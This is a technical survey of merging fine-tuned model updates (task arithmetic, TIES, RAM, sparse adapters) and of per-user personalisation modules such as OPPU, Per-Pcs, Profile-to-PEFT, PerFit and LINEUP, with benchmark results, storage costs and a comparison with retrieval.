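The constant λ sets the strength of the update. A value of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, a value between 0 and 1 weakens the update, and a negative value reverses it. For a matrix with a LoRA adapter, τ is (α/r)BA.

Suppose a model has three weights. Update A comes from training on mathematics and update B from training on programming, and they move weight 3 in opposite directions.

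| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Update A | +0.40 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Update B | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Base + A + B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Base + average of A and B | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Base + half of A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Base − A | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

Adding the updates gives weights 1 and 2 their full changes but moves weight 3 by only +0.10, which is a third of A's change and in the opposite direction to B's. Averaging also halves the changes to weights 1 and 2, although A and B don't conflict there.

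Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned it on toxic online comments until a classifier marked 57% of its outputs as toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The toxic share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Directly training the model to assign lower probability to toxic comments also removed the toxic output, but it destroyed the model's ability to write. These results show that the model produced toxic text less often after subtraction, but they don't show that it had lost the ability to produce it.

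Ilharco and colleagues tested addition mainly on image classifiers. A model built by adding two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and one built by adding eight kept 91.2%. The vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, which the researchers guessed was why they interfered so little.

### Trimming, voting and routing

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, traced interference to two causes. Many weights change during fine-tuning without affecting the result much, and these unimportant changes dilute important ones from other models. Updates can also disagree about the direction in which a weight should move. Their method has three steps:

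1. **Trim.** Keep the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector and set the others to zero. On eleven tasks, this barely affected the separate models.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

If trimming keeps all the changes in the three-weight example, the total for weight 3 is +0.10, so the elected sign is positive. The merged update is (+0.40, −0.20, +0.30), which includes all of A's changes but drops B's change to weight 3. On T5-Large, an older language model, TIES averaged 76.9%, compared with 59.6% for plain averaging and 88.8% for the separate models. TIES therefore recovered more than half of the loss from plain averaging, but remained 11.9 points below the separate models.

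DARE, a related method, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) proposed RAM, which averages the changes that several models share and keeps changes made by only one model at full strength. They merged three agents trained by reinforcement learning, one each for coding, using tools and remembering long texts. The original agents averaged 64.4% when each was tested in its own field. On the same tests, the merged model averaged 64.8% with RAM and 63.3% with the best older method. A version of RAM that also strengthens the unshared changes averaged 66.6%, though its strength setting was the best of five compared on those tests.

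A developer can avoid merging by keeping the adapters separate and using a router to choose one for each request. The skills then can't interfere with each other, but running the model costs more.

| Method | Extra preparation | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Minutes of arithmetic, plus tests to choose λ | One model of the original size |
| TIES, DARE or RAM | The same, with more settings to choose | One model of the original size |
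| Routing between adapters | Building a router | One base model, the router and every adapter |
| Routing between fully fine-tuned models | Building a router | Every model in full |

Unmerged adapters also add the delay mentioned earlier, and if the router picks the wrong adapter, the user gets the wrong skill.

### Merging twenty sparse adapters

If each update changes only a few weights, different updates should be less likely to change the same ones. Arnob, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts*. They trained the 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3-mini separately on 20 language tasks, with up to 10,000 examples each. The sparse adapter for each task changed a tenth of the weights in the query, key and value matrices. They reselected these weights every 100 steps during the first pass through the data, then kept the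 selection fixed. To merge the adapters, they averaged the changes to each weight over only the tasks that had trained it.

The table gives average Rouge-L scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The "new tasks" are ten tasks that none of the adapters were trained on.

| Method | The 20 trained tasks | Ten new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse adapters, averaged | 51.4 | 43.1 |
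| LoRA adapters, averaged | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged | 45.3 | 39.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, merged with TIES | 50.2 | 46.2 |
| One model trained on all 20 tasks together | 77.2 | 54.0 |

Among the merged models, sparse adapters scored highest on the trained tasks, but only 1.2 points above full fine-tuning with TIES. On new tasks they scored slightly below LoRA and three points below TIES. Joint training beat every merged model by a wide margin on both sets of tasks. Before merging, the sparse adapters averaged 77.5 on their own tasks, so merging lowered their score by a third.

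Sparse updates can still overlap heavily when there are many of them. If 20 tasks each chose a tenth of the weights at random, the chance that none of the other 19 tasks had chosen a given weight would be 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, so about 86% of each adapter's weights would be shared with at least one other task.

### Do updates to different weights combine cleanly?

It seems natural that two updates can't interfere if they change different weights, but a model with two weights is enough to show that they can. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, both equal to 1, and the right answer is twice the input. One training run raises w₁ to 2 and another raises w₂ to 2. Either model is correct. The updates have no weight in common and are exactly perpendicular, yet the model with both multiplies its input by 4. In general,

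(w₁ + a)(w₂ + b) = w₁w₂ + aw₂ + bw₁ + ab

The term ab appears only when both updates are present. A language model has dozens of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so the updates can interact in this way at many points.

Arnob and colleagues measured how much performance a task loses when merging changes weights that were not trained for it. For each task, they first used the merged values only for the weights in that task's mask and left all other weights at their base values. Performance fell by 20.6% compared with the unmerged adapter, because other tasks had altered the shared weights. Adding the rest of the merged update lowered performance by another 13.1 percentage points, so changes to weights outside the task's mask caused nearly two fifths of the total loss.

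When Yuan and colleagues added the changes unique to one agent to the base model, its performance in the other agents' fields barely fell. This seems to be the opposite of the previous finding, but the base model didn't contain the other agents' updates, so the experiment couldn't detect interactions between two trained skills.

### Reinforcement learning and the "sparsity curse"

In June 2026, *Sparsity Curse* reported that merging often ruined models trained with reinforcement learning, even though their updates seem ideal for merging because they leave many stored weights unchanged. One experiment combined a mathematics model and a programming model trained from the same base model, which had 1.5 billion weights. Both had changed 18.5% of the weights, and only 1.9% of the weights had moved in opposite directions. The programming model alone solved 36.6% of the HumanEval problems and the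 mathematics model alone solved 32.9%, but the model made by averaging them solved only 15.2%.

Dilution doesn't explain this well. RAM keeps unshared changes at full strength, and it did no better (14.6%). In another test, two 7-billion-weight mathematics models both scored above their base model's 71.5% on the MATH benchmark, but averaging their weights produced a model that scored 63.0%. If averaging had merely weakened the two updates, the merged model should have scored between the base model and the two original models.

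*Sparsity Curse* attributes the failures to the near-perpendicular updates described earlier. In this account, each training run finds its own fragile shortcut, and averaging two shortcuts may produce something that works as neither. When the models conflict over a weight, the paper's remedy, SAR-Merging, favours the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight, as measured by Fisher information. It raised the HumanEval score to 30.9%, still below the scores of both parent models, and it needs a set of example problems to compute the sensitivities.

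The programming model's reported scores are 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K, which suggests that the marking program was rejecting correct answers. The models also came from different developers, with different data and training lengths, so the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which seemed to merge better, isn't controlled.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, ran a more controlled comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on five skills with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, then merged the models from each method in pairs. When merged with TIES, the supervised models lost 19% of their performance and the reinforcement-learning models lost 7.1%. Reinforcement learning also changed the weights much less. In mathematics, its update was about an eighth as long as the supervised one,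 so there was less for another model's update to disrupt when the two were merged.

Two later studies merged three or five skills at once. *No Task Vector Is an Island* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) added the task vectors at full strength, and *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scaled them by λ = 0.6. The table compares each merged model with separate specialists tested on their own skills.

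| Study and model | Skills | Specialists | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, SmolLM3-3B | 3 | 31.9% | 32.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 5 | 57.2% | 54.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 5 | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 5 | 53.8% | 53.7% |

Wu and colleagues also measured the angles between the updates in a middle layer. Even the most similar pair, mathematics and science, had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 on the 4-billion-weight model and 0.05 on the larger one. The updates were almost perpendicular, as in *Sparsity Curse*, but they combined well, so being perpendicular can't be enough to make merging fail. The two-weight example shows that it isn't enough to make merging succeed either. Unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so we can't learn much from the angle about whether two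 skills will work together.

The type of training may still make some difference to how well updates combine. Zhou and colleagues tested four merging rules on two models. In every case, updates from on-policy distillation kept more of their specialists' performance than updates from reinforcement learning, though the distilled specialists were slightly weaker to begin with.

### Several skills for one user

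A merged model's good average score can hide a loss in the skill a particular user cares about. In the tests by Wu and colleagues on the 4-billion-weight model, the merged model did better at competition mathematics than the mathematics specialist, apparently because the science and programming updates helped. But it did worse than the instruction-following specialist on IFBench, a test of obeying detailed instructions. That specialist had raised the score from 30.3% to 49.0%, while the merged model scored 41.0%. Someone who merges a mathematics adapter with one for following a house style should therefore test the merged model on each skill separately.

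Merging makes most sense when the updates already exist. Training the five specialists took Wu and colleagues 5,220 GPU-hours on the smaller model, and merging them took minutes. Training one model on all five skills from the start took 3,042 GPU-hours and gave an average of 62.3%. Distilling the finished specialists into one model took a further 741 GPU-hours and preserved instruction following much better, at 47.3%. A user who downloads other people's adapters usually has neither the training data nor the computing resources for these alternatives.

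Routing works well if each request needs only one skill, but it doesn't help someone who wants a program written in their own style, which needs two adapters at once. Switching on two unmerged LoRA adapters adds both corrections to each matrix's output, which is mathematically the same as adding their task vectors. Keeping the files separate makes it easy to turn one off or change its strength, but it doesn't prevent interference while both are on. With TIES, removing one skill means repeating the merge without it, because every update influenced the choice of signs.

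The preferences themselves can also conflict. One adapter may make a model answer in a single sentence, and another may make it explain every step. Adding them might produce medium-length answers that satisfy neither preference. The user may want short answers by email and full explanations when studying, but a fixed sum of the two updates can't switch between these styles unless the training examples included the situation as well as the style.

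## How can a model be given a separate module for each user?

A developer can train an adapter on one person's records instead of adding up ready-made adapters for separate preferences. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known method of this kind, One PEFT Per User (OPPU), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the general name for LoRA and similar methods.

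### A shared adapter, then a private one

OPPU trains two LoRA adapters, one after the other. The developer first trains an adapter on a task, such as tagging films, with data from many other people, and merges it into the base model. The model learns what the task is and which answers it may give, but nothing about the user in question. The developer then freezes the merged model and trains a new adapter on one user's history:

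W_u = W + ΔW_task + (α/r)B_uA_u

All users share W and ΔW_task, and only A_u and B_u are specific to user u. Tan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and gave each user a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices. As in the earlier LoRA example, each adapter has about 4.2 million trained numbers, or 0.06% of the model. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports 17 MB of storage per user, which matches the size of those numbers at 32 bits each.

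Some user histories already have the form of training examples. A film-tagging history, for instance, pairs each description with the tag the user chose. Other histories are only loosely related to the task. If the task is to rewrite a sentence in the user's style and the history contains only old tweets, OPPU trains the adapter to predict each next token in those tweets.

OPPU can also work with retrieval. Both adapters then train on prompts that include relevant records from the user's past. For each training example, the program searches only earlier records, as it would have to in real use. The drawback is that whoever runs the model sees the retrieved records.

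### What LaMP asks for

Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on LaMP, a 2023 benchmark for personalised language models. It has seven public tasks:

- choosing which of two papers a researcher would cite
- sorting a journalist's article into one of 15 categories
- choosing one of 15 tags for a film as a particular user would
- predicting the rating, from 1 to 5, that goes with a user's product review
- writing a headline in a journalist's style
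- writing a title for a researcher's abstract
- rewriting a sentence as one of the user's tweets

For each task, the test covered the 100 users with the longest histories. The average history ranged from 56 records for films to 960 for product reviews. The first three rows below give accuracy. The rating row gives the average error in stars, so lower is better. The last three rows give ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words with what the person wrote.

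| Task | Test questions | Shared adapter only | Plus private adapter | Plus private adapter and one retrieved record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 123 | 65.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| News categories | 6,033 | 78.7% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Film tags | 3,302 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Ratings (error) | 112 | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.196 |
| Headlines | 6,275 | 18.6 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Paper titles | 107 | 47.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
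| Tweets | 109 | 52.7 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

The private adapter improved every score, but the evidence is much stronger for some scores than for others. On film tags it gained 12.2 points over more than 3,000 questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On citations it gained 2.4 points, or three more correct answers out of 123. On ratings, the total error over 112 reviews fell from 25 stars to 20. The last column also includes the effect of retrieval, which raised most of the scores even without a private adapter.

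Each LaMP user does only one task, so the benchmark can't show whether an adapter trained on someone's film tags would help or hurt when the same person asks for a headline.

### The cost of a million adapters

At 17 MB each, a million adapters take up 17 terabytes. Training time depends on the length of the user's history. In the original OPPU experiments, training 100 adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours, or about 7 seconds to 7 minutes each. *Personalized Pieces* reports a longer time, about 20 minutes per user for product ratings on one graphics processor. OPPU also has little data to learn from when a user has just joined. Later methods try to reduce these problems, mostly by reusing what the model has learned from other people.

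### Assembling pieces of other people's adapters

*Personalized Pieces* introduces Per-Pcs, which builds a new user's adapter from parts of existing ones. The developer groups users with similar histories into 50 clusters and picks the most active member of each as a "sharer", assuming that person agrees. The developer trains an ordinary OPPU adapter for each sharer and splits it into pieces, each made up of the A and B matrices for one adapted weight matrix. For each piece, the developer then trains a short vector, called a gate, to identify the hidden states for which the piece is useful. This training takes about 50 steps.

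When a new user signs up, the program runs their history through the model and works upwards from the first layer:

1. At each adapted matrix, compare the incoming hidden states with every sharer's gate by cosine similarity, and add up the results over the tokens.
2. Keep the few pieces with the highest totals and turn those totals into weights w that sum to 1.
3. Combine the pieces, ΔW_u = Σ w_s B_s A_s, and use the result to compute the input for the next layer.

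The program repeats this for every record in the history and averages the combinations. This requires no training, and the service only has to store which pieces it chose and their weights. With 50 sharers and 64 adapted matrices there are 3,200 pieces, so even a weight for every piece would fit in 13 KB. Tan and colleagues report a smaller saving, 38 times less storage than OPPU, presumably because they also count the shared pool of pieces. Assembly took about a seventh of OPPU's training time.

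Per-Pcs was tested on 100 randomly chosen users rather than the most active ones. Without retrieval, it matched OPPU on product ratings and headlines and did slightly better on citations. On film tags it scored 41.0%, compared with 46.3% for OPPU and 34.0% for the model without personalisation, a little over half of OPPU's gain. Someone whose taste in films doesn't resemble any mixture of the sharers' tastes would probably gain less.

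### Generating an adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is a set of weights for another network. In Profile-to-PEFT, which Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, describe, it writes a user's whole LoRA adapter in one pass. The base model first summarises the user's history, and the program adds a few records relevant to the current request. A separate embedding model turns this profile into a vector e. For each matrix to be adapted, the hypernetwork f then computes

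(A_u, B_u) = f(e, m, l)

where m and l are learned codes for the type of matrix and the layer. To train f, the developers insert the generated adapters into the frozen base model, measure how well it predicts what each training user did next, and adjust f to reduce the loss.

Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds, about seven and a half hours. After that, each new user took 0.57 seconds, compared with 20.4 seconds to train an OPPU adapter in the same study. By the paper's estimate, the total time, including the initial training, falls below OPPU's after about 1,450 users. At these speeds, producing a million adapters one at a time would take 237 days with OPPU and just under a week with Profile-to-PEFT, including the initial training. The rank-8 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B hold about 2.5 million numbers each, or 10 MB at 32 bits, but the service can delete an adapter and generate it again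 from the profile. The adapter can also change from one request to the next, because the profile includes records chosen for the current request.

On users held out at random, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0% on the three classification tasks, compared with 56.8% for OPPU, and also had a higher average on writing tasks. But OPPU did better on several individual tasks. It sorted 78.1% of news articles correctly, compared with 71.6% for Profile-to-PEFT, and its average rating error was 0.28 stars instead of 0.38. For those tasks, training on the person's own records seems to capture information that a short profile leaves out.

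The hypernetwork did better than OPPU on users unlike those in its training set, scoring 58.1% on classification compared with OPPU's 52.8%. Training on more varied users helped, but adding more users of the same kinds made little difference.

It is less clear how much of the benefit depends on the individual. With a random user's profile, the hypernetwork's adapters still scored 57.0% on these unusual users, only 1.1 points below the result with the right profile, while the base model alone scored 53.2%. But in a separate test with shuffled profiles, the score fell to 53.5%, which suggests that the right profile does matter.

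### Shifting hidden states

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, change the hidden states instead of the weights. They first measured how personal information affects the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. For each user, they averaged a middle layer's hidden state at the last token of the query, once with relevant records in the prompt and once without, and took the difference. These differences pointed largely in one direction shared across users, with smaller individual departures. On the tweet task, three directions accounted for 80% of the variation. Random text of the same length caused a much smaller shift, so the effect wasn't only due to longer prompts.

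That 80% includes the large common shift, so three directions may not be enough to capture the differences between people. On headlines, reaching 80% took 34 directions.

PerFit applies the ReFT formula twice. The first edit, with parameters trained on everyone's data, turns the hidden state h into h₁. The second has the same form, but its parameters come from training on one user's history:

h_u = h₁ + R_uᵀ(W_uh₁ + b_u − R_uh₁)

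Suppose the shared edit turns a neutral headline style into the terse style most journalists use. The personal edit then only has to capture how one journalist departs from that style, for example by writing headlines as questions.

The personal part has 0.0010% to 0.0117% as many parameters as the model, depending on the task, which is roughly 0.3 to 3 MB at 32 bits per parameter. It still needs training for each user. PerFit scored 63.0% on film tags and 20.7 on headlines, compared with OPPU's 60.0% and 19.1, but did slightly worse on tweets (52.5 against 53.9). These OPPU scores are identical to those in the original OPPU paper, so they may have been copied from it rather than measured in a new run under the same conditions.

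The study's most useful comparison is between training with and without the shared stage. PerFit scored 46.6% on film tags with only the shared edit and 59.9% with only a personal edit of the same small size. The shared stage mattered even more for LoRA. A personal LoRA adapter trained directly on the base model sorted 59.1% of news articles correctly, while OPPU, which learns the task from other people first, reached 81.0%. One person's history is often too little data for a model to learn both the task and that person's preferences.

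### Merging similar users' adapters, then refining

MTA (short for Merge-then-Adapt) is meant for people with short histories. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MTA*, build a bank of adapters from "anchor" users, whom they choose in much the same way as Per-Pcs chooses sharers. For a new user, the program finds the two anchors with the most similar histories and merges their adapters Θ in proportion to the similarities s:

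Θ_merged = (s₁Θ₁ + s₂Θ₂) / (s₁ + s₂)

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the first anchor gets a weight of 57% and the second 43%. The service can use the weighted anchors alone, which requires no training and almost no storage, or add a private rank-4 adapter trained on the user's own records. That adapter is half the size of a rank-8 one on the same matrices.

The test users had only 10 records each for film tags and headlines, 50 for citations and paper titles, and 100 for ratings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MTA beat OPPU on all five tasks, scoring 24.0 to OPPU's 21.4 on headlines, 52.9 to 48.4 on paper titles, and 44.4% to 41.7% on film tags. But every film-tag accuracy reported is a multiple of 1/72, so that test probably had only 72 questions, and MTA's lead there would be two correct answers.

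Both steps seem to help. On film tags, the small private adapter alone scored 29.2%, the merged anchors alone 36.1%, and the two together 44.4%. But the merged anchors may have helped partly by teaching the model the task, not just similar users' tastes, because MTA skips OPPU's shared task training. Merging two randomly chosen anchors would have shown how much the similarity mattered, but the study did not test this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that users who resemble none of the anchors will benefit less, and that the bank will go out of date as people's interests change.

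### Recombining shared directions

OPPU gives every user a new set of low-rank directions, even though the shared adapter already contains directions that are useful for the task. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, let each user mix those shared directions differently. Their method keeps the shared A and B matrices and puts a small square matrix C_u between them. Leaving out the constants that scale each term, the formula for one weight matrix is

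W_u = W + BC_uA + b_ua_u

The matrix A reduces the incoming vector to 64 numbers, C_u mixes them differently for each user, and B expands them again. C_u has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, however large W is. The last term is an ordinary rank-4 LoRA update, private to the user, for changes that the shared directions can't express.

A more compact version, PLUME-s, cuts that last term to rank 1 and adds one low-rank update that all layers share. It does this because OPPU adapters were very similar from layer to layer, which suggests that they store much the same information many times.

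On Mistral-7B, PLUME and PLUME-s both scored within about half a point of OPPU on three long writing tasks. On headlines, OPPU scored 23.8, PLUME 21.5 and PLUME-s 24.3. Both versions still require training for each user, which took only 4 to 8% less time than OPPU's training.

Li and colleagues report that PLUME needs over 95% fewer parameters per user than OPPU, but they compare it with a rank-64 OPPU adapter on every matrix. That adapter has 168 million parameters, 40 times as many as the original rank-8 adapter from 2024, which has 4.2 million. By the paper's count, PLUME has 11.4 million and the compact version, PLUME-s, has 3.7 million, so PLUME-s is about the same size as the original OPPU adapter. The larger baseline is partly justified, because OPPU did worse on these tasks at lower ranks.

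### Comparing the methods

The table gives sizes at 32 bits per number and leaves out whatever all users share.

| Method | What the service stores per user | Approximate size | Training at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU | A rank-8 adapter | 17 MB | Yes |
| Per-Pcs | Choice of pieces and their weights | At most 13 KB | No |
| Profile-to-PEFT | A profile, or the generated adapter | 10 MB if it keeps the adapter | No |
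| PerFit | A personal edit of hidden states | 0.3 to 3 MB | Yes |
| MTA | Choice of anchors and a rank-4 adapter | Half of a rank-8 adapter | Optional |
| PLUME-s | Mixing matrices and small corrections | 16 MB | Yes |

Ranking the methods by quality is harder, because the studies used different base models and different users, and none compared all six methods on the same people. Without retrieval, OPPU scored 60.0% on film tags in its own paper, 46.3% in the Per-Pcs study, 41.7% in the MTA study and 39.1% in the main Profile-to-PEFT test. These gaps are larger than most differences between methods within any one study.

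Storage alone is also a weak reason to choose a complicated method, since seventeen terabytes fits on a handful of ordinary disks. For a large service, the time to train each user's module, and to retrain it as the user's habits change, is likely to matter more. This favours Per-Pcs and Profile-to-PEFT. For a small number of users with long histories, OPPU is simpler and did at least as well on many tasks.

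### Running many adapters on one server

To answer many users at once, a server keeps their adapters unmerged and works in three steps:

1. Look up the user behind each request and copy any missing adapters into the graphics processor's memory.
2. Multiply the vectors from all the requests by the shared matrix W in one operation.
3. Multiply each vector by its own user's A and B, and add the result to the output of step 2.

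For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and rank 8, step 3 takes only 1/256 as many multiplications as step 2. But it takes more than 1/256 of the time, because the processor reads W once for the whole batch but has to fetch a different A and B for every user. This extra fetching is one reason unmerged adapters add delay.

Most users are inactive at any given moment, so their adapters can stay on disk or in ordinary memory. Ten gigabytes of spare graphics memory holds nearly 600 adapters of 17 MB each, and a connection that carries 25 GB per second can load another in under a millisecond.

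The same approach works for the other methods with small changes. PerFit adds a different shift to each request's hidden states. PLUME can multiply by the shared A and B for all users at once, and needs separate calculations only for C_u and the small corrections. As Li and colleagues describe it, MTA permanently merges the anchors' adapters into the base model before training the private adapter. On a shared server, that would require a full copy of the model for each user, so an operator would have to keep the anchors' adapters unmerged and add their outputs.

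Replacing the base model is a bigger problem because an adapter only works with the weights it was trained on. A service that moves to a newer model has to retrain every OPPU adapter, so it must have kept every user's history. With Per-Pcs, it would retrain the 50 sharers' adapters and then reassemble everyone else's. With Profile-to-PEFT, it would retrain one hypernetwork.

### Adapters in products

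Companies have mostly used adapters for features and developers' projects. In 2024 Apple described adapters that specialise its on-device model for features such as summarising and proofreading. The device loads and swaps these adapters as needed, and everyone who uses a feature gets the same one. In 2025 Apple also let app developers train their own adapters, and told them to train a new one for each version of its model.

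Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, lets developers and researchers train LoRA adapters on open-weight models through an API. A developer could use it to train one adapter per customer, but would have to collect each customer's history, decide when to retrain, and send each request to the right adapter.

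## How much of a user's module is personal, and does it beat retrieval?

Private adapters for the same task may all learn much the same thing. If they do, a service trains and stores it again for every user. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) looked for this duplication in 350 OPPU adapters from four LaMP tasks. They then built LINEUP, a method that shares almost everything between users and trains only eight numbers for each one.

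### Overlap between private adapters

Sui and colleagues found the output directions that best described the updates of one group of users, then measured how much of other users' updates lay along them. For an update matrix D and a set of perpendicular directions Q, each of length 1, that share is

share = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, called the energy. The update (3, 4) has an energy of 9 + 16 = 25, so the first axis captures 9/25 of it, or 36%.

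In a 4,096-dimensional space, 32 shared directions captured 54.1% to 67.9% of the energy, depending on the task, compared with 0.78% (32/4,096) for 32 random directions.

The personal part of an adapter could be larger or smaller than the remaining third to a half. Two people with opposite tastes could share all their directions, because updates of +3 and −3 along the same axis have opposite effects. Some of the remaining energy may also be noise from training, which the analysis can't separate from personal information because it used only one trained adapter per user.

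As a control, Sui and colleagues shuffled the training records among made-up users and trained an adapter for each. Directions from these adapters still captured 37.7% to 53.6% of the energy of real users' updates. Keeping real users' records together added another 14 to 21 percentage points. Most of the overlap therefore doesn't depend on this grouping, and probably comes from the task and the training procedure.

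The usefulness of a direction also changed from one request to the next. The researchers estimated how strengthening each of eight shared directions would affect the loss on individual requests. On news categories, the rankings of these directions had an average correlation of 0.40 between two requests from the same user and 0.06 between requests from different users. But differences between requests from the same user still accounted for 61% of the variation on news categories and 83% on film tags. An ordinary private adapter can't adjust its weights to these differences because it applies the same update to every request.

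### How LINEUP works

LINEUP replaces the private adapter with a bank of 32 shared "factors". Each factor is a rank-4 LoRA adapter covering the query and value matrices in every layer. Other people's data trains the whole bank at once, and the model then handles a new user's request in four steps:

1. **Score the factors.** The program averages the token embeddings (the model's input vectors) of the user's records, reduces the result to 256 numbers and computes a score for each factor.
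2. **Make a shortlist.** It keeps the 4 highest-scoring factors for classification and ratings, or 16 for writing tasks.
3. **Adjust for the request.** The current prompt raises or lowers those scores. The program keeps the top four factors and turns their scores into weights w that sum to 1.
4. **Apply a personal correction.** In one to three middle layers, it shifts the hidden state using the user's eight-number code c.

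The two changes to the model are

ΔW = Σ wₖFₖ and h′ = h + Vc

where Fₖ is the update from factor k and V is a shared matrix that turns the eight numbers into a full-sized shift. Suppose only two factors are active, with history scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and the request changes these to 0.5 and 1.5. The weights are proportional to e^0.5 and e^1.5, so the first factor gets 27% and the second 73%. Another request from the same person could reverse that balance.

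A shared formula predicts a starting value for the code from the user's history, and ten training steps then refine it. Only the code changes for that user. The private adapter in the same study has 4.19 million parameters.

### The main results

Sui and colleagues tested all the methods on Llama-2-7B. In the table, "no personalisation" means a model trained on the task with other people's data. The figures for ratings are average errors in stars, and those in the last three rows are ROUGE-1 scores.

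| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Ratings (error) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines | 18.6 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| Paper titles | 47.7 | 50.4 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| Tweets | 52.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

LINEUP had the best average on every task, but some of its leads are small. It beat PerFit's 81.8% on news categories by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between LINEUP's training runs. The ratings test has only 112 questions, and LINEUP's lead over the private adapter adds up to about three stars across all of them.

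Retrieval beat the private adapter on news and nearly matched it on tweets, even though the retrieval method was weak. It put only one past record in the prompt, chosen by BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula.

Without its eight-number correction, LINEUP still scored 63.4% on film tags, more than the private adapter. The correction added only 1.1 points. When a random shortlist replaced the one based on the user's history, the score without the correction fell to 49.7%. Personal information therefore matters here, but LINEUP gets most of it by using the history to choose among shared factors, and it needs very little training on the individual.

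That division depends on the design. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also combined a shared network that reads the user's history with a small part trained for each user. That part is a prefix, a set of trained vectors placed before the prompt, containing about 32,000 numbers. With the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the full system scored 75.1% on film tags and 65.7% without the personal prefix, so training on the individual added over nine points.

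### Storage for 1,024 users

Sui and colleagues estimate that serving 1,024 users would take 151 MB with LINEUP, 1.61 GB with PerFit and 8.60 GB with private adapters. These figures use 16 bits per number and leave out the base model. Almost all of LINEUP's storage is shared, so it takes more space than private adapters for 16 users or fewer. The codes for a million users would add only 16 MB.

However, the estimate leaves out users' histories. LINEUP needs each user's records, or at least the 256-number summary of them, to choose factors. Cao and colleagues' system stores a vector for every past record. For 1,000 users with 1,000 records each, that takes 8.2 GB, about as much as 1,000 private adapters, even though each user's prefix is small.

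### Users with short histories

Sui and colleagues simulated new users by shortening the same people's histories and keeping the test questions fixed. The table shows accuracy on news categories, where the model without personalisation scored 78.3%.

| Records available | Retrieval | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| 32 | 78.8% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| All (220 on average) | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

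Retrieval made the model worse when there was only one record to retrieve. The program had to put that record in the prompt even if it was irrelevant, and an article on another subject may have misled the model.

LINEUP's early lead may not come entirely from personalisation, since its factors had extra training on other people's data. Testing the trained system with another user's history would show how much of the gain depends on having the right person's.

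The headline-generation results raise the same doubt about private adapters. Training on a single past headline raised the score from 18.6 to 21.5, and training on the full history raised it only to 21.6. A model can learn little about a journalist's style from one headline, so most of that gain probably came from learning about headlines in general.

### A comparison that favoured retrieval

Earlier work found a much larger advantage for retrieval. In *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) tested both approaches on seven LaMP tasks using FlanT5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion weights. They trained 37,560 private adapters, which took up about 18 TB. Compared with no personalisation, retrieval improved scores by an average of 14.92%, private adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%.

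Their retrieval, which put four records in the prompt, was stronger than the LINEUP study's. On film tags, plain keyword search raised accuracy from 35.9% to 38.7%. The best version, which chose a suitable search method for each request, raised it to 43.0%.

Their private adapters, however, barely changed the results. The film-tag score was 36.0% at best, and raising the rank from 8 to 64 made no difference. Short histories probably don't explain this, because these users had 87 film records on average, compared with 56 in the LINEUP study, where a private adapter added almost 15 points.

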